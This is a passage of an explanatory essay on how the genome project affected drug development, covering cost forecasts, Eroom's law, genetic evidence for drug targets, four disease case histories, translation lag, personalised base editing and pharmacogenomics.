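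Other genomics companies got their best products from sources other than genomics. Millennium's was the cancer drug bortezomib, which came from a company it bought in 1999. The Japanese company Takeda bought Millennium for $8.8 billion in 2008. Incyte wound down its database in 2004 and became a conventional drug developer. Celera could not charge much for a sequence when the public project was giving one away, so it moved into drugs and then diagnostic tests.

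### Two forecasts from 2001

In 2001, two groups of analysts gave drug companies very different forecasts of how the genomic data they had bought would affect their costs.

The Boston Consulting Group estimated that a new drug cost $880 million to develop. According to its press release, *Boston Consulting Group Quantifies Benefits of Genomic Technologies for Streamlined Drug Discovery* (2001), companies that used the available genomic tools well could save up to $300 million and two years per drug. A second instalment in July, on using genetics to choose targets and patients, put the best-case saving at more than $500 million per drug but called the approach "a high-stakes game", according to Drug Discovery Online's *Potential for high risks, huge rewards in drug research and development* (2001).

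The investment bank Lehman Brothers and the consultancy McKinsey expected costs to rise first, according to their 109-page study, *The Fruits of Genomics: Drug Pipelines Face Indigestion Until The New Biology Ripens*. Joe Dougherty, a senior analyst at Lehman, told Osborne that genomics was giving companies many targets that nobody had tried before, and that they did not yet have reliable ways to check whether a target mattered in a disease. More drugs would therefore fail, especially in phase 2, which he described as the point "where you find out that you didn't quite understand the biology". He expected about five difficult years, with an upturn in 2005. In the meantime, better chemistry, better toxicology and more careful selection of patients would probably help at least as much as the new genomic tools.

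The genomics companies objected to the study. A spokesman for CuraGen said it had left out the growing power of computers, which could sort through the many drug targets and shorten the work.

Lehman and McKinsey were much closer to the truth. In 2003 the consultancy Bain & Company calculated that the cost of discovering, developing and launching a drug had risen by 55 percent in five years, to nearly $1.7 billion. It blamed higher spending at each stage and a drop in the success rate from 14 to 8 percent. Much like Dougherty, the trade journal In Vivo said in *Testing Drugs Against New Targets* that companies were taking on a new kind of risk because, for most of the targets genomics had revealed, nobody had evidence of a role in starting or sustaining a disease.

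The upturn did not come in 2005. That March, Robert Ruffolo, head of research at the drug company Wyeth, told a London conference that drugs from genomics would arrive more steadily toward the end of the decade, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Discovery and development impacts on pharma R&D* (2005).

The Boston group's figures are hard to refute outright, because they were savings that companies "could" make if they took the right decisions. The group also identified failures as the most important cost. They made up 75 percent of the $880 million, so avoiding them would save more than speeding up the successes. The group calculated that dropping one in ten targets at the start could save an average of $200 million per drug. But a company would have to know which tenth to drop, and in 2001 it could not work that out from a list of genes.

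### Eroom's law

Drug development had been getting less productive long before anyone sequenced a genome. In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and his colleagues named this trend Eroom's law. Eroom is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve exponentially. They counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, and found that the number had halved about every nine years since 1950:

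N(t) = N₀ × 2^(−t/9),

where N₀ is the number in 1950 and t is the years since then. Sixty years contain 6.7 halvings, so by 2010 a dollar of research was producing about a hundredth as many drugs as in 1950. DNA sequencing and several other laboratory methods became thousands of times cheaper over part of the same period.

The table shows how drug approvals and costs changed around the time of the genome project. The approvals for 1996 come from Duncan, and the later range comes from Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. The cost estimates up to 2005 come from *Development costs for a new pharmaceutical*, a chart by the German industry association vfa. The latest comes from OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), in which the company argues for using AI in drug research. The estimates are based on different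 methods, so only the general direction is reliable.

| Period | New drugs approved in the United States | Estimated cost per new drug, including failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | A peak of 53 in 1996 | $231 million (1991) to $610 million (1999) |
| 2000 to 2010 | Mostly 20 to 30 a year | $802 million (2001); $970 million to $1.6 billion (2005) |
| Since 2010 | About twice as many; 59 in 2018 and 50 in 2024 | About $2.6 billion |

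These figures show no sign of a turning point in 2003. Someone in 2001 who ignored genomics and assumed that the Boston group's $880 million would keep doubling every nine years would have forecast about $1.2 billion for 2005, well inside the published range. Lehman and McKinsey therefore deserve only partial credit for expecting costs to rise, since the old trend already implied this. Their explanation, that untested targets would fail in phase 2, was more original.

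Scannell gives two main reasons for the decline. One is that successful drugs remain available. A good drug becomes cheap when its patent expires and stays just as effective, so a new drug for the same disease has to be better to be worth paying for. Generic drugs made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90 percent today. Companies have therefore moved toward diseases where research has always gone badly, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease.

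The other reason concerns the tests that companies use before they try a drug in people. Scannell calls a test's ability to rank drugs in the order in which they would work in patients its "predictive validity". Animal tests for high blood pressure, for example, were good at this and led to effective drugs. Those drugs became cheap generics, which left little reason to use the tests again. The tests still in use often represent the disease badly, as with advanced cancers. Cheap sequencing mainly gave companies more candidates, but according to Scannell, a better test is usually worth more than being able to try tens or even hundreds of times as many.

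The downward trend ended around 2010. Scannell partly credits genetics, because researchers can now find patients whose disease has the same simple genetic cause and build a laboratory test that reproduces it. This works best for rare diseases, so the number of patients who could benefit from the average new drug has fallen even as approvals have doubled. The recovery is small compared with the earlier decline. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* (2026) cites a figure of less than one new drug per billion dollars in 2018.

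### Drugs with genetic support

Most drugs that enter human trials still fail. A 2004 analysis by Ismail Kola and John Landis found that the ten largest companies won approval for 11 percent of the drugs they tested in people, according to GEN (2009). OpenAI cites a more recent figure of 7.9 percent. About half of failures happen because the drug does not work and about a quarter because it is not safe, according to *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* (2026).

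Genetics can help with the first problem. If people born with a less active version of a protein seldom get a disease, a drug that blocks the protein has a better chance of preventing it. This evidence is somewhat like the result of a drug trial, and it comes from people rather than mice.

In 2015 Matthew Nelson and his colleagues at GlaxoSmithKline estimated that drugs supported by genetic evidence were about twice as likely to get from phase 1 to approval. Minikel, Painter and colleagues, including Nelson, repeated the work with far more data in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024). They used a commercial database of drug programmes to list all 29,476 pairs of a target and a disease that companies had worked on since 2000. They then collected 81,939 links between genes and traits from catalogues of single-gene diseases and from genome-wide association studies.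 They counted a pair as genetically supported if the target's gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar one. About 7 percent of the pairs qualified.

The main result is a ratio of two success rates:

RS = (X_G / N_G) ÷ (X_0 / N_0).

N_G is the number of genetically supported programmes that entered a phase, and X_G is the number that advanced from it. N_0 and X_0 are the same counts for programmes without genetic support. Multiplying the ratios for the three phases of human trials gave an overall relative success of 2.6. The advantage was larger in phases 2 and 3 than in phase 1, which mainly tests safety. Relative success was 3.7 for targets linked to single-gene diseases.

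Variants with weak effects on disease were as useful as strong ones in the search for new drugs. A drug can block most of a protein, even though a variant may change the amount of that protein only slightly. Statins, for example, are among the most successful drugs ever made, but common variants in the gene for the protein they block have only a small effect on cholesterol. Many geneticists had expected weak variants to be less useful, because a variant that barely changes the risk of heart disease seems unlikely to lead to a good heart drug.

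### How solid the estimate is

The 2.6 figure comes from comparing past programmes rather than from an experiment. Companies rarely chose these targets because of the genetics, and in most cases geneticists found the link later. For example, six years after belimumab was approved, a study of Sardinians linked a variant that raises the level of the drug's target to lupus and multiple sclerosis. This timing is an advantage, because enthusiasm for genetics cannot have influenced how companies ran those trials. But targets with genetic support may also differ from others in ways that make success more likely, such as being better understood.

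In *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, King, Davis and Degner (2019) at the drug company AbbVie tested the 2015 estimate more rigorously by checking whether the original genetic links predicted which drugs would advance over the next five years. Links to single-gene diseases did. Links from genome-wide association studies had a weaker effect, which they could not clearly distinguish from zero in any of their independent tests. These association links predicted progress much better when the variant probably altered the protein itself, which left little doubt about the gene responsible.

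This suggests that the weak point is linking variants to genes. Most variants from association studies lie outside the coding parts of genes, so researchers have to work out which gene each one affects. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* compared two elaborate methods for doing this with simply picking the nearest gene. Neither was better than picking the nearest gene at identifying the targets of approved drugs.

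Outsiders also cannot easily reproduce the figure of 2.6, because Minikel and colleagues took their data on drug programmes from a proprietary database. *ct-validation* (2026) presents free software for running the comparison on public data.

Much higher estimates of how many drugs have genetic support depend on looser definitions of support. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* reports that about 60 percent of recently approved drugs have it, far more than Minikel and colleagues' strict matching would allow. *Integration of genetic evidence to identify approved drug targets* (2026) warns of confirmation bias when researchers count indirect links, such as those to related traits. There are thousands of traits to choose from, so almost any successful target will be linked to at least one.

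### Why total output moves slowly

The 2.6-fold advantage applies to few drug programmes. Minikel and colleagues found that only 4.8 percent of the pairs of drug target and disease then in human trials had genetic support.

Suppose that 1,000 programmes enter phase 1 and 100 of them, or 10 percent, end in approval. If a share g of the programmes has genetic support and q is the success rate of the others, the overall success rate is

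P = q × (1 − g) + 2.6q × g = q × (1 + 1.6g).

If 10 percent of all programmes succeed (P) and 4.8 percent of programmes are supported (g), then unsupported programmes succeed about 9.3 percent of the time (q) and supported ones about 24 percent. The table shows how the total changes with the supported share.

| Share with genetic support | Approvals from supported programmes | Approvals from the others | Total |
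|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93 | 93 |
| 4.8 percent | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| 9.6 percent | 23 | 84 | 107 |
| 50 percent | 121 | 46 | 167 |

At the current share, genetic support adds about 7 approvals to the 93 there would have been without it. Doubling the share adds another 7. Approvals can easily vary by more than that from year to year, so someone who looked only at the totals would probably not notice the effect. King and colleagues cite a similar calculation, based on the 2015 estimate, in which raising the supported share from 15 to 50 percent would cut the research cost of each launched drug by 22 percent, give or take 13.

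The share also changes slowly. Minikel and colleagues cite figures showing that programmes companies started because of genetic evidence took an average of 13 years from the genetic discovery to the first human trial, and 21 years from the discovery to approval. These averages come from few cases, mostly single-gene diseases. If they held for common diseases, a drug based on a target from the first large association studies of 2007 would reach patients around 2028.

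Companies could make more use of the existing genetic evidence. Minikel and colleagues looked at 1,147 drug targets that companies had already tried in people and that had genetic support for at least one disease. Companies had tested only a third of these targets against a disease with that support. They had run 17 times as many programmes for diseases without genetic support as for diseases with it.

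But most genetic links will never lead to a drug, partly because many proteins have no site where a drug can act. In type 2 diabetes, for example, the yield has been low. Of 19 genes that cause single-gene forms of diabetes or related syndromes, 4 encode targets of approved diabetes drugs. Before 2020, association studies had linked 217 genes to the disease, but these added only one approved target. Newer studies added 645 genes and two more approved targets. The ratio of 2.6 applies to drugs that have already reached human trials, and is a poor guide to the chance that a newly discovered gene will lead to a drug.

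Genetic evidence can also help predict a drug's side effects. Minikel and Nelson (2025), in *Human genetic evidence enriched for side effects of approved drugs*, found that a side effect was twice as likely if the drug's target had a genetic link to a similar trait. A company that checks for such links can drop a risky target early or watch for the side effect in trials.

### Life expectancy as a test

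Joyner and Paneth found no effect of the genome project on life expectancy. Other critics have plotted life expectancy and cancer deaths in the United States, Australia, Germany and Finland. Both measures had been improving since the 1980s or 1990s, and neither improved faster after the project finished.

Average life expectancy is a weak test of whether genomics has helped anyone. If a disease affects one newborn in 4,000, a drug that gives every patient 30 more years of life would raise the average by 30 / 4,000 of a year, or less than three days. By comparison, American life expectancy fell by more than two years between 2019 and 2021, mainly because of covid-19 and drug overdoses. A dozen such drugs would be a major advance for medicine, but their effect would be too small to see on a graph of life expectancy.

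These critics were also writing too early, in the late 2010s. With a lag of 21 years from discovery to approval, few drugs that began with the finished sequence of 2003 would have reached patients by then. If new drugs become harder to find every year, as Scannell argues, medicine may need better tools just to keep improving at the same rate, so a steady trend doesn't prove that nothing new contributed to it. He thinks the healthy years of life that new drugs add can't be measured with any precision, because diagnosis, surgery and the use of older drugs all change at the same time.

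Life expectancy is a better test of the boldest forecasts. Eliminating all deaths from cancer would add about three years to the American average. Collins had predicted that treatment would be completely transformed by 2015 to 2020. If that had included cures for most cancers and for heart disease, life expectancy would have risen noticeably.

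## From a known gene to a treatment in four diseases

Minikel and colleagues report an average of 21 years from a genetic discovery to an approved drug. The histories of four conditions show in more detail where the time went. Cystic fibrosis, sickle cell disease and Huntington's disease each result from a fault in a single gene, and scientists had found all three faults before 2000. The fourth history begins in 2003, when researchers found that a gene called PCSK9 helps to control cholesterol.

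### Cystic fibrosis

Lap-Chee Tsui, Jack Riordan and Francis Collins announced in 1989 that they had found the cystic fibrosis gene. It encodes CFTR, a protein that lets chloride pass through the membranes of cells in the lungs, pancreas and gut. When the protein is missing or faulty, thick mucus clogs the airways, and repeated infections destroy the lungs. Nearly nine in ten patients carry at least one copy of the same mutation, F508del, which removes one amino acid from the protein.

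Laboratories worked out the mechanism in only about three years. By 1992 they had shown that CFTR is a chloride channel and that the F508del version misfolds, so the cell destroys most of it before it reaches the membrane.

The obvious treatment was to give the lungs a working copy of the gene. Doctors first tried this in 1993, using a modified cold virus to carry the gene. But the lungs are good at keeping viruses out, the immune system attacked the virus, and any effect soon faded. More than twenty years later, a British trial that used fatty droplets instead of a virus produced only a small benefit.

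A search for drugs to repair the faulty protein went better. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American charity, began paying a San Diego company for this work in 1998, and Vertex Pharmaceuticals bought the company in 2001. Its chemists put the faulty gene into cells, added a dye that responds when the channel opens, and used robots to test more than 200,000 compounds. They then tested the best ones on airway cells from patients' lungs that had been removed during transplants. Those cells had the patients' own defect, so the test had what Scannell calls high predictive validity.

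The first product, ivacaftor, entered human trials in 2006, and American regulators approved it in January 2012. It opens channels that reach the membrane but stay shut, which is the problem in only about 4 percent of patients. Patients with F508del also need drugs that help the protein fold. An early combination, approved in 2015, improved lung function by about 3 percentage points. The triple therapy approved in October 2019 improved it by about 14 points and suits up to 90 percent of patients. In the United States, the predicted life span of a newborn with cystic fibrosis rose from under 40 years around 2010 to about 60 by 2023.

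The triple therapy has a list price of more than $300,000 a year. Jonathan Guo and colleagues estimated in 2022 that only about 12 percent of the world's patients were taking it. Doctors are now treating younger children. Vertex (2026) announced in October that some children aged 2 to 5 had recovered pancreatic function on its newest combination, Alyftrek.

### Gene therapy after 1999

The failure in the lungs was one of several problems for gene therapy, the treatment of disease by adding, silencing or changing genes in a patient's cells. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of the liver disease OTC deficiency, joined a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Doctors injected a modified cold virus carrying the missing gene. He had a massive immune reaction and died four days later. The FDA halted the university's gene therapy trials.

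The first clear success came from Paris in April 2000, two months before the White House ceremony. Alain Fischer and his colleagues restored the immune systems of infants born without a working one by adding a gene to their bone marrow cells. But 5 of the first 20 children treated in Paris and London later developed leukaemia, and one died. The virus that carried the gene inserted itself at unpredictable places in the DNA, and in several of the children it switched on a nearby gene that drives cell growth.

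After Gelsinger's death but before the leukaemias, Collins forecast that gene therapy would succeed for a few conditions by 2010. Researchers spent much of the following decade developing safer carriers, including the adeno-associated virus (AAV), which rarely inserts itself into the patient's DNA. Europe approved its first gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2012, and the United States followed in 2017 with a treatment for a form of blindness.

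By mid-2026 the FDA had approved about a dozen gene therapies for inherited diseases, according to BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy*. Safety problems have continued. Some patients in studies of sickle cell disease and haemophilia developed cancer, and two patients died after treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Many of the treatments cost more than $1 million, and only a few have sold well. BioMarin withdrew its haemophilia therapy after weak sales.

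### Sickle cell disease

Of the four diseases, sickle cell disease was the first to have its cause identified. In 1949 Linus Pauling's laboratory showed that patients have an abnormal form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. By 1957 Vernon Ingram had traced the difference to a single amino acid in the protein. When oxygen runs low, the altered molecules stick together in stiff rods and bend the cell into a sickle shape. These cells block small blood vessels, causing severe pain, strokes and early death.

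This knowledge did not suggest an obvious treatment. Red blood cells are packed with haemoglobin, so a drug would have to act on an enormous number of molecules. Babies with the disease are healthy for their first few months, while they still have fetal haemoglobin, a form that the mutation does not affect, and this was the most useful clue. The cancer drug hydroxyurea raises fetal haemoglobin in many patients, and the FDA approved it for adults with sickle cell disease in 1998. But nobody knew what normally turned fetal haemoglobin off.

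Sickle cell research was also short of money. Faheem Farooq and colleagues reported in 2020 that the US government spent about $2,800 on research per person with cystic fibrosis and about $800 per person with sickle cell disease, while charities spent about $7,700 and $100. Most people with sickle cell disease in the United States are Black, and no sickle cell charity was as rich as the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation.

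Researchers found the missing switch through genome-wide association studies, which showed in 2007 and 2008 that common variants in a gene called BCL11A are associated with higher levels of fetal haemoglobin in adults. At the end of 2008, Vijay Sankaran, Stuart Orkin and their colleagues showed that the BCL11A protein turns fetal haemoglobin off. In 2011, Orkin's group cured mice of sickle cell disease by removing the gene from their blood-forming cells. But other tissues need BCL11A, so a treatment had to leave the gene working there. In 2013, the group found a stretch of DNA that boosts the gene's activity only in developing red blood cells.

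In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues had already described how to program CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, to cut DNA at a chosen place. Vertex and CRISPR Therapeutics used this method to develop Casgevy. Doctors collect a patient's blood-forming stem cells, technicians at a factory cut the booster to disable it, and doctors return the cells to the patient, where they make red blood cells rich in fetal haemoglobin. The treatment leaves the sickle mutation in place. In the main trial, 29 of the 31 patients with enough follow-up had no severe pain crisis for at least a year. Britain approved Casgevy in November 2023, and the United States followed three weeks later.

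Few patients have had the treatment. Before the edited cells are infused, chemotherapy has to destroy the patient's own bone marrow, which can cause infertility and means weeks in hospital. The American list price is $2.2 million. Sales reached $99 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly six times the figure a year earlier, according to The Biotech Times' *CRISPR Therapeutics posts $99m CASGEVY quarter as pipeline advances* (2026). At the list price, that is about 45 patients, including some with the related disease beta thalassaemia. Vertex has estimated that about 16,000 Americans have sickle cell disease severe enough to qualify, and treating them at 45 a quarter would take almost 90 years.

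Vertex (2026) announced in July that the FDA had lowered the minimum age for the treatment from 12 to 2. *Vertex wins MHRA backing for wider Casgevy use* (Pinching, 2026) reports that children in England can now have it from age 5 under an agreement with the National Health Service. However, most babies with sickle cell disease are born in sub-Saharan Africa, where few hospitals can offer this kind of care.

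### PCSK9 and cholesterol

In 2003 researchers in Paris and Montreal studied French families with dangerously high levels of LDL, the "bad" cholesterol that builds up in artery walls. They traced the cause to variants in the gene PCSK9. Liver cells remove LDL from the blood with receptors on their surface, and the PCSK9 protein marks those receptors for destruction. The families' variants made the protein more active, which left their liver cells with too few receptors.

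Since too much PCSK9 seemed harmful, having less of it might be protective, so Jonathan Cohen and Helen Hobbs, of the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, looked for people with broken copies of the gene. In 2006, they reported that 2.6 percent of the 3,363 Black Americans in a 15-year study carried such a copy. The carriers' LDL was 28 percent lower than that of noncarriers, and their risk of coronary heart disease was 88 percent lower. The second figure is imprecise because only one of the 85 carriers had developed heart disease. Other researchers found a healthy young woman who made no detectable PCSK9, which suggested that a drug could safely block the protein.

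Companies already knew how to make antibodies that block a protein in the blood. Trials in people began around 2009, and the FDA approved two PCSK9 antibodies in the summer of 2015, twelve years after the discovery in the French families. The trials behind these approvals mainly measured LDL, which the antibodies cut by about 60 percent. Regulators accepted this evidence because decades of statin trials had shown that lowering LDL prevents heart attacks. A trial can show that a drug lowers LDL within weeks or months, while showing that it prevents heart attacks may take years and many thousands of patients.

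FOURIER, one of the longer trials that came later, was published in 2017. It followed 27,564 patients with heart or artery disease for a median of about two years. Of those who took the antibody evolocumab, 9.8 percent had a heart attack, a stroke or another of the events the trial counted, compared with 11.3 percent on placebo. The relative reduction of 15 percent was far smaller than the 88 percent in the Dallas study, although the drug lowered LDL by more than the broken gene did. The likely reason is that carriers have low LDL from birth, while the patients in FOURIER already had damaged arteries. Researchers had correctly predicted from the genetics that blocking PCSK9 would help, but the genetics did not show how much it would help people who started late.

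Uptake was slow at first because the antibodies cost about $14,000 a year and American insurers often refused to pay. The makers cut their list prices by more than half in 2018 and 2019. Newer drugs are easier to take. Inclisiran is injected only twice a year after the first doses, and enlicitide, a daily pill from Merck, lowered LDL by more than half in a large trial in 2025.

### Huntington's disease

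Huntington's disease usually begins in middle age and gradually destroys control of movement, thought and mood. James Gusella and his colleagues mapped the gene to chromosome 4 in 1983, but researchers needed another ten years to find it. The disease is caused by too many repeats of the sequence CAG near the start of the gene for a protein called huntingtin. People with 40 or more repeats almost always develop the disease if they live long enough. Laboratories could test for the repeats as soon as researchers found the gene, but most people at risk have chosen not to be tested because no treatment slows the disease.

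Researchers still dispute how the repeat kills brain cells. Most treatments have aimed to lower the amount of huntingtin, but cells need the normal protein, and mouse embryos without it die. People who lacked PCSK9 had shown that lowering that protein was safe, but there is no such evidence for huntingtin.

The first drug of this kind to reach a large trial was tominersen, which doctors inject into the spinal fluid. Early trials from 2015 showed that it lowered the amount of faulty huntingtin protein there. Roche stopped dosing in the phase 3 trial in March 2021, after patients on the more frequent dose did worse than those on placebo. Unlike LDL in heart disease, the amount of huntingtin in spinal fluid had not predicted whether patients would benefit.

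AMT-130 is a gene therapy from the company uniQure. Surgeons infuse an AAV virus through fine tubes into the striatum, the part of the brain that the disease damages first. There it delivers a gene for a small piece of RNA that blocks production of both normal and faulty huntingtin, according to HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years*. The first patients had the surgery in 2020. In the American study, 16 patients received the therapy and 10 had sham surgery. Four of those 10 crossed over to treatment after about a year, according to uniQure (2026). This left no randomised comparison for the later years, so the company compared its patients with similar people in Enroll-HD, which follows people with the disease without treating them.

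In September 2025 uniQure announced that the high dose had slowed the disease by 75 percent over three years. The calculation is

slowing = 1 − (decline in treated patients ÷ decline in untreated patients),

where decline is the average fall on a scale that combines movement, thinking and daily function. A year later, uniQure (2026) published results for more patients and a fourth year. At three years, 15 high-dose patients had declined by 0.28 points and the comparison group by 1.39, so the slowing was 80 percent. At four years the figures were 0.90 for 12 patients and 1.61 for the comparison group. The estimated slowing was then 44 percent, and the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.144).

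The company blames the comparison group. By the fourth year, 53 percent of that group's data were missing, and the people who dropped out had been getting worse faster than those who stayed, so the untreated group looked healthier than it should have. That is reasonable, but it cannot explain why the treated patients' own decline grew from 0.28 to 0.90. On a simpler scale of daily function, the gap between treated and untreated patients held steady. The high-dose group also did much better than the low-dose group, a comparison that does not depend on Enroll-HD. But each dose group had only 12 patients, so differences between the two groups at the start could explain some of the high-dose group's better results.

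The FDA has had trouble deciding whether this is enough. In March 2026 it appeared to change its position on the trial's design, according to HDBuzz. In June it agreed to consider the three-year data from 12 patients as the main basis for an application. *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA* (Bell, 2026) calls this a U-turn that followed the departures of two senior officials, Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad. The company applied in September, and the FDA aims to decide by 1 May 2027. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* reports that the company is also preparing a trial of about 200 people, two-thirds of whom will receive the therapy. The trial will follow participants for three years, so there will be no firm answer before about 2030.

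### The four timelines

The table gives the main dates for each disease. For sickle cell disease, the later steps refer to Casgevy.

| Step | Cystic fibrosis | Sickle cell disease | PCSK9 and cholesterol | Huntington's disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene or mutation found | 1989 | 1957; BCL11A variants 2007 | 2003 | 1993 |
| Mechanism understood | By 1992 | 1949 to 1957; BCL11A's role 2008 | 2004 to 2006 | Still disputed |
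| First candidate | Gene therapy, 1993 (failed) | Edited stem cells, mid-2010s | Antibodies, by 2009 | Tominersen, 2015 (failed) |
| Trials of the successful or leading treatment | 2006 to 2011 (ivacaftor) | From 2018 | From 2009; heart attack and stroke results 2017 and 2018 | From 2020 (AMT-130) |
| First approval | 2012; triple therapy 2019 | 2023 | 2015 | FDA decision due May 2027 |
| Wide access | Since about 2020, in rich countries | Not yet | Growing since the price cuts of 2018 and 2019 | None |
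| Years from gene to approval | 23, or 30 for most patients | 66, or 16 from BCL11A | 12 | At least 34 |

The genome sequence would have saved time mainly in the first row, by shortening the ten-year searches for the cystic fibrosis and Huntington's genes. After the genes were found, developing a treatment took 30 years for cystic fibrosis and has taken more than 33 for Huntington's. Collins and Clinton had seen gene searches become much faster and expected the rest of medicine to speed up too.

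The later steps were easier for PCSK9 because healthy people without the protein had shown that blocking it was safe, an antibody could reach it in the blood, and a routine blood test showed within weeks whether a drug was working. Huntington's disease has none of these advantages. A drug has to reach cells deep in the brain, and the disease advances so slowly that each trial takes years. HDBuzz's *Turning down huntingtin* reports that a single dose of another drug, Alnylam's brezosiran, lowered huntingtin for a long time. Alnylam plans to start a trial in 2027 to test whether that slows the disease.

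The cause of sickle cell disease was known for decades before anyone found a practical way to act on it. Casgevy depended more on the genome project than the other treatments did, because association studies of BCL11A used the project's maps of human variants. As with statins, the treatment has a large effect even though the BCL11A variants have a modest one.

### How long translation usually takes

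Several studies have measured translation lag across medicine. Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis, John Ioannidis and their colleagues published one of the best known in *Science* in 2008. They took 32 treatments that very widely cited clinical studies had found effective and traced each back to its first description. The median lag was 24 years, and half of the lags were between 14 and 44 years. The median was 44 years for treatments whose benefits later studies contradicted or found to be smaller, and 17 years for the rest.

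Another common figure is 17 years from research to practice. In 2011 Zoë Slote Morris, Steven Wooding and Jonathan Grant reviewed 23 papers on such lags in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*. Three of the papers had arrived at 17 years, but each had measured a different part of the process. Researchers disagreed about where to start and stop measuring, and often reported averages with little information about how much cases varied. Casgevy's lag to approval can be counted as 66 years from the discovery of the mutation, 16 from the BCL11A variants or 11 from the description of CRISPR.

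These averages also leave out treatments that never arrive. A study of approved drugs would omit Huntington's disease, which has one of the longest lags. In 2003 Contopoulos-Ioannidis and her colleagues started instead with 101 papers from leading basic science journals of 1979 to 1983 that promised a medical use. Two decades after publication, 27 of the promised technologies had reached a randomised trial, five had a licence, and only one was in wide use.

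Collins's estimate of 15 to 20 years was therefore reasonable for a single successful treatment. But he applied it to all of therapeutic medicine, and that forecast could have been right only if most treatments had succeeded and few had taken longer than average.

### A treatment made for one infant

The shortest lag so far was for a baby known as KJ, who was born in August 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency. His liver lacked a working enzyme for clearing ammonia, which the body produces when it digests protein and which can quickly damage the brain. About half of babies with the severe form die in infancy. A liver transplant can cure the disease, but KJ was too young to have one safely. The enzyme works one step before the one that Jesse Gelsinger lacked. KJ's doctors, at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and the University of Pennsylvania, worked in the same city where Gelsinger had been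 treated.

Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and Kiran Musunuru led the team that treated him. The team used base editing, a form of CRISPR that changes one DNA letter into another without cutting through both strands. They designed an editor for one of KJ's two faulty copies of the gene, tested it in cells and animals, and packed the instructions for making the editor inside tiny fatty particles, which collect in the liver after an infusion. KJ received the first of three doses in February 2025. Getting from diagnosis to treatment took six months, according to NIH's *Infant with rare, incurable disease is first to successfully receive personalized gene therapy treatment*.

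KJ could then eat more protein and needed less medicine to control his ammonia, and he went home in June. He still needed some medicine, so the treatment was not a complete cure. His doctors could not measure how many of his liver cells the editor had changed, because taking a sample would have been too risky. They also had no untreated twin to compare him with, though babies with such a severe form rarely improve without treatment.

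Most of the work came before those six months. Scientists already knew the gene and what its enzyme does. David Liu's laboratory at Harvard had introduced base editing in 2016, and regulators had approved a drug carried by similar fatty particles in 2018. Musunuru had co-founded a company that used base editing to turn off PCSK9 in the liver. Once these tools existed, the main new part was a short piece of RNA that guides the editor to a particular place in the DNA. Researchers can replace that piece for the next patient and keep most of the rest.

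Others are now trying to repeat this. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026) announced in July that a federal research agency had awarded it up to $38.9 million over five years to develop personalised gene editing. The FDA has published a plan for testing treatments made for very few people, and the company Aurora is trying to build a business on it, according to BioPharma Dive. Beam Therapeutics is testing a base editor for a liver disease in which patients have to eat starch day and night to keep up their blood sugar. After a single dose, the first two patients could fast for 15 hours and no longer needed the starch (The Biotech Times, *Beam Therapeutics reports base editing proof of concept in GSDIa trial*, 2026).

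So far, these successes have mostly been in the liver, where the particles go naturally. For blood diseases, doctors can edit cells outside the body, but they still need chemotherapy to make room for them. Nobody has an equally reliable way to get an editor into most cells of the brain, muscles or lungs, so a team could design an editor for Huntington's disease within months and still be unable to deliver it. Editing also cannot bring back cells that have already died. Cost is another limit. Musunuru estimated that KJ's treatment cost close to as much as a liver transplant, more than $800,000, even though several companies had discounted their work. A company that develops a treatment for one child can't recover its costs from other patients unless regulators let it reuse the safety evidence for the next child.

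## Choosing drugs by a patient's or a tumour's genes

KJ's doctors built a new treatment around one patient's DNA. Using DNA to choose among existing drugs is much cheaper. Collins expected gene tests to be standard practice for many drugs by 2020, and he expected doctors to match cancer therapy to each tumour's molecular fingerprint. The gene tests rely on inherited variants, which stay the same for life, while tumour matching relies on mutations that arose in the cancer, which keeps mutating during treatment.

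### How genes alter the effect of a drug

Pharmacogenomics is the use of a patient's genes to choose a drug or its dose. Many of the genes involved encode liver enzymes that process drugs. If a patient takes a drug regularly, its average level in the blood settles at

C = R / CL,

where R is the rate at which the drug enters the blood and CL is the clearance, the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour. A patient whose variants halve the clearance will have twice the usual level on the same dose. Fluorouracil, a common chemotherapy drug, shows how dangerous this can be. An enzyme called DPD breaks down most of each dose, and the few people who lack the enzyme can die from a normal course of treatment.

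Other drugs do nothing until an enzyme converts them. Codeine relieves pain because the enzyme CYP2D6 turns some of it into morphine. People without a working copy of the gene get little relief from codeine, while people with extra copies can make a dangerous amount of morphine.

Some variants leave the drug's level unchanged but cause the immune system to react to it. The best example is the HIV drug abacavir.

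### Abacavir

HLA proteins on the surface of cells display fragments of the cells' contents to the immune system. Abacavir fits into a groove in one version of these proteins, HLA-B*57:01, and changes which fragments it displays. Immune cells then attack the patient's own tissues. Before patients were tested for HLA-B*57:01, about 5 to 8 percent of those taking abacavir developed fever, a rash and other symptoms in the first weeks of treatment, and taking the drug again could kill them.

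In 2008 Simon Mallal and his colleagues published PREDICT-1, a trial of 1,956 HIV patients from 19 countries. Doctors tested half the patients for the variant and kept carriers off abacavir. Everyone in the other half took the drug. Fever and rashes have many causes in people with HIV, so the researchers used a skin patch test to confirm which were immune reactions to abacavir. They confirmed reactions in 2.7 percent of the untested group and in none of the tested group.

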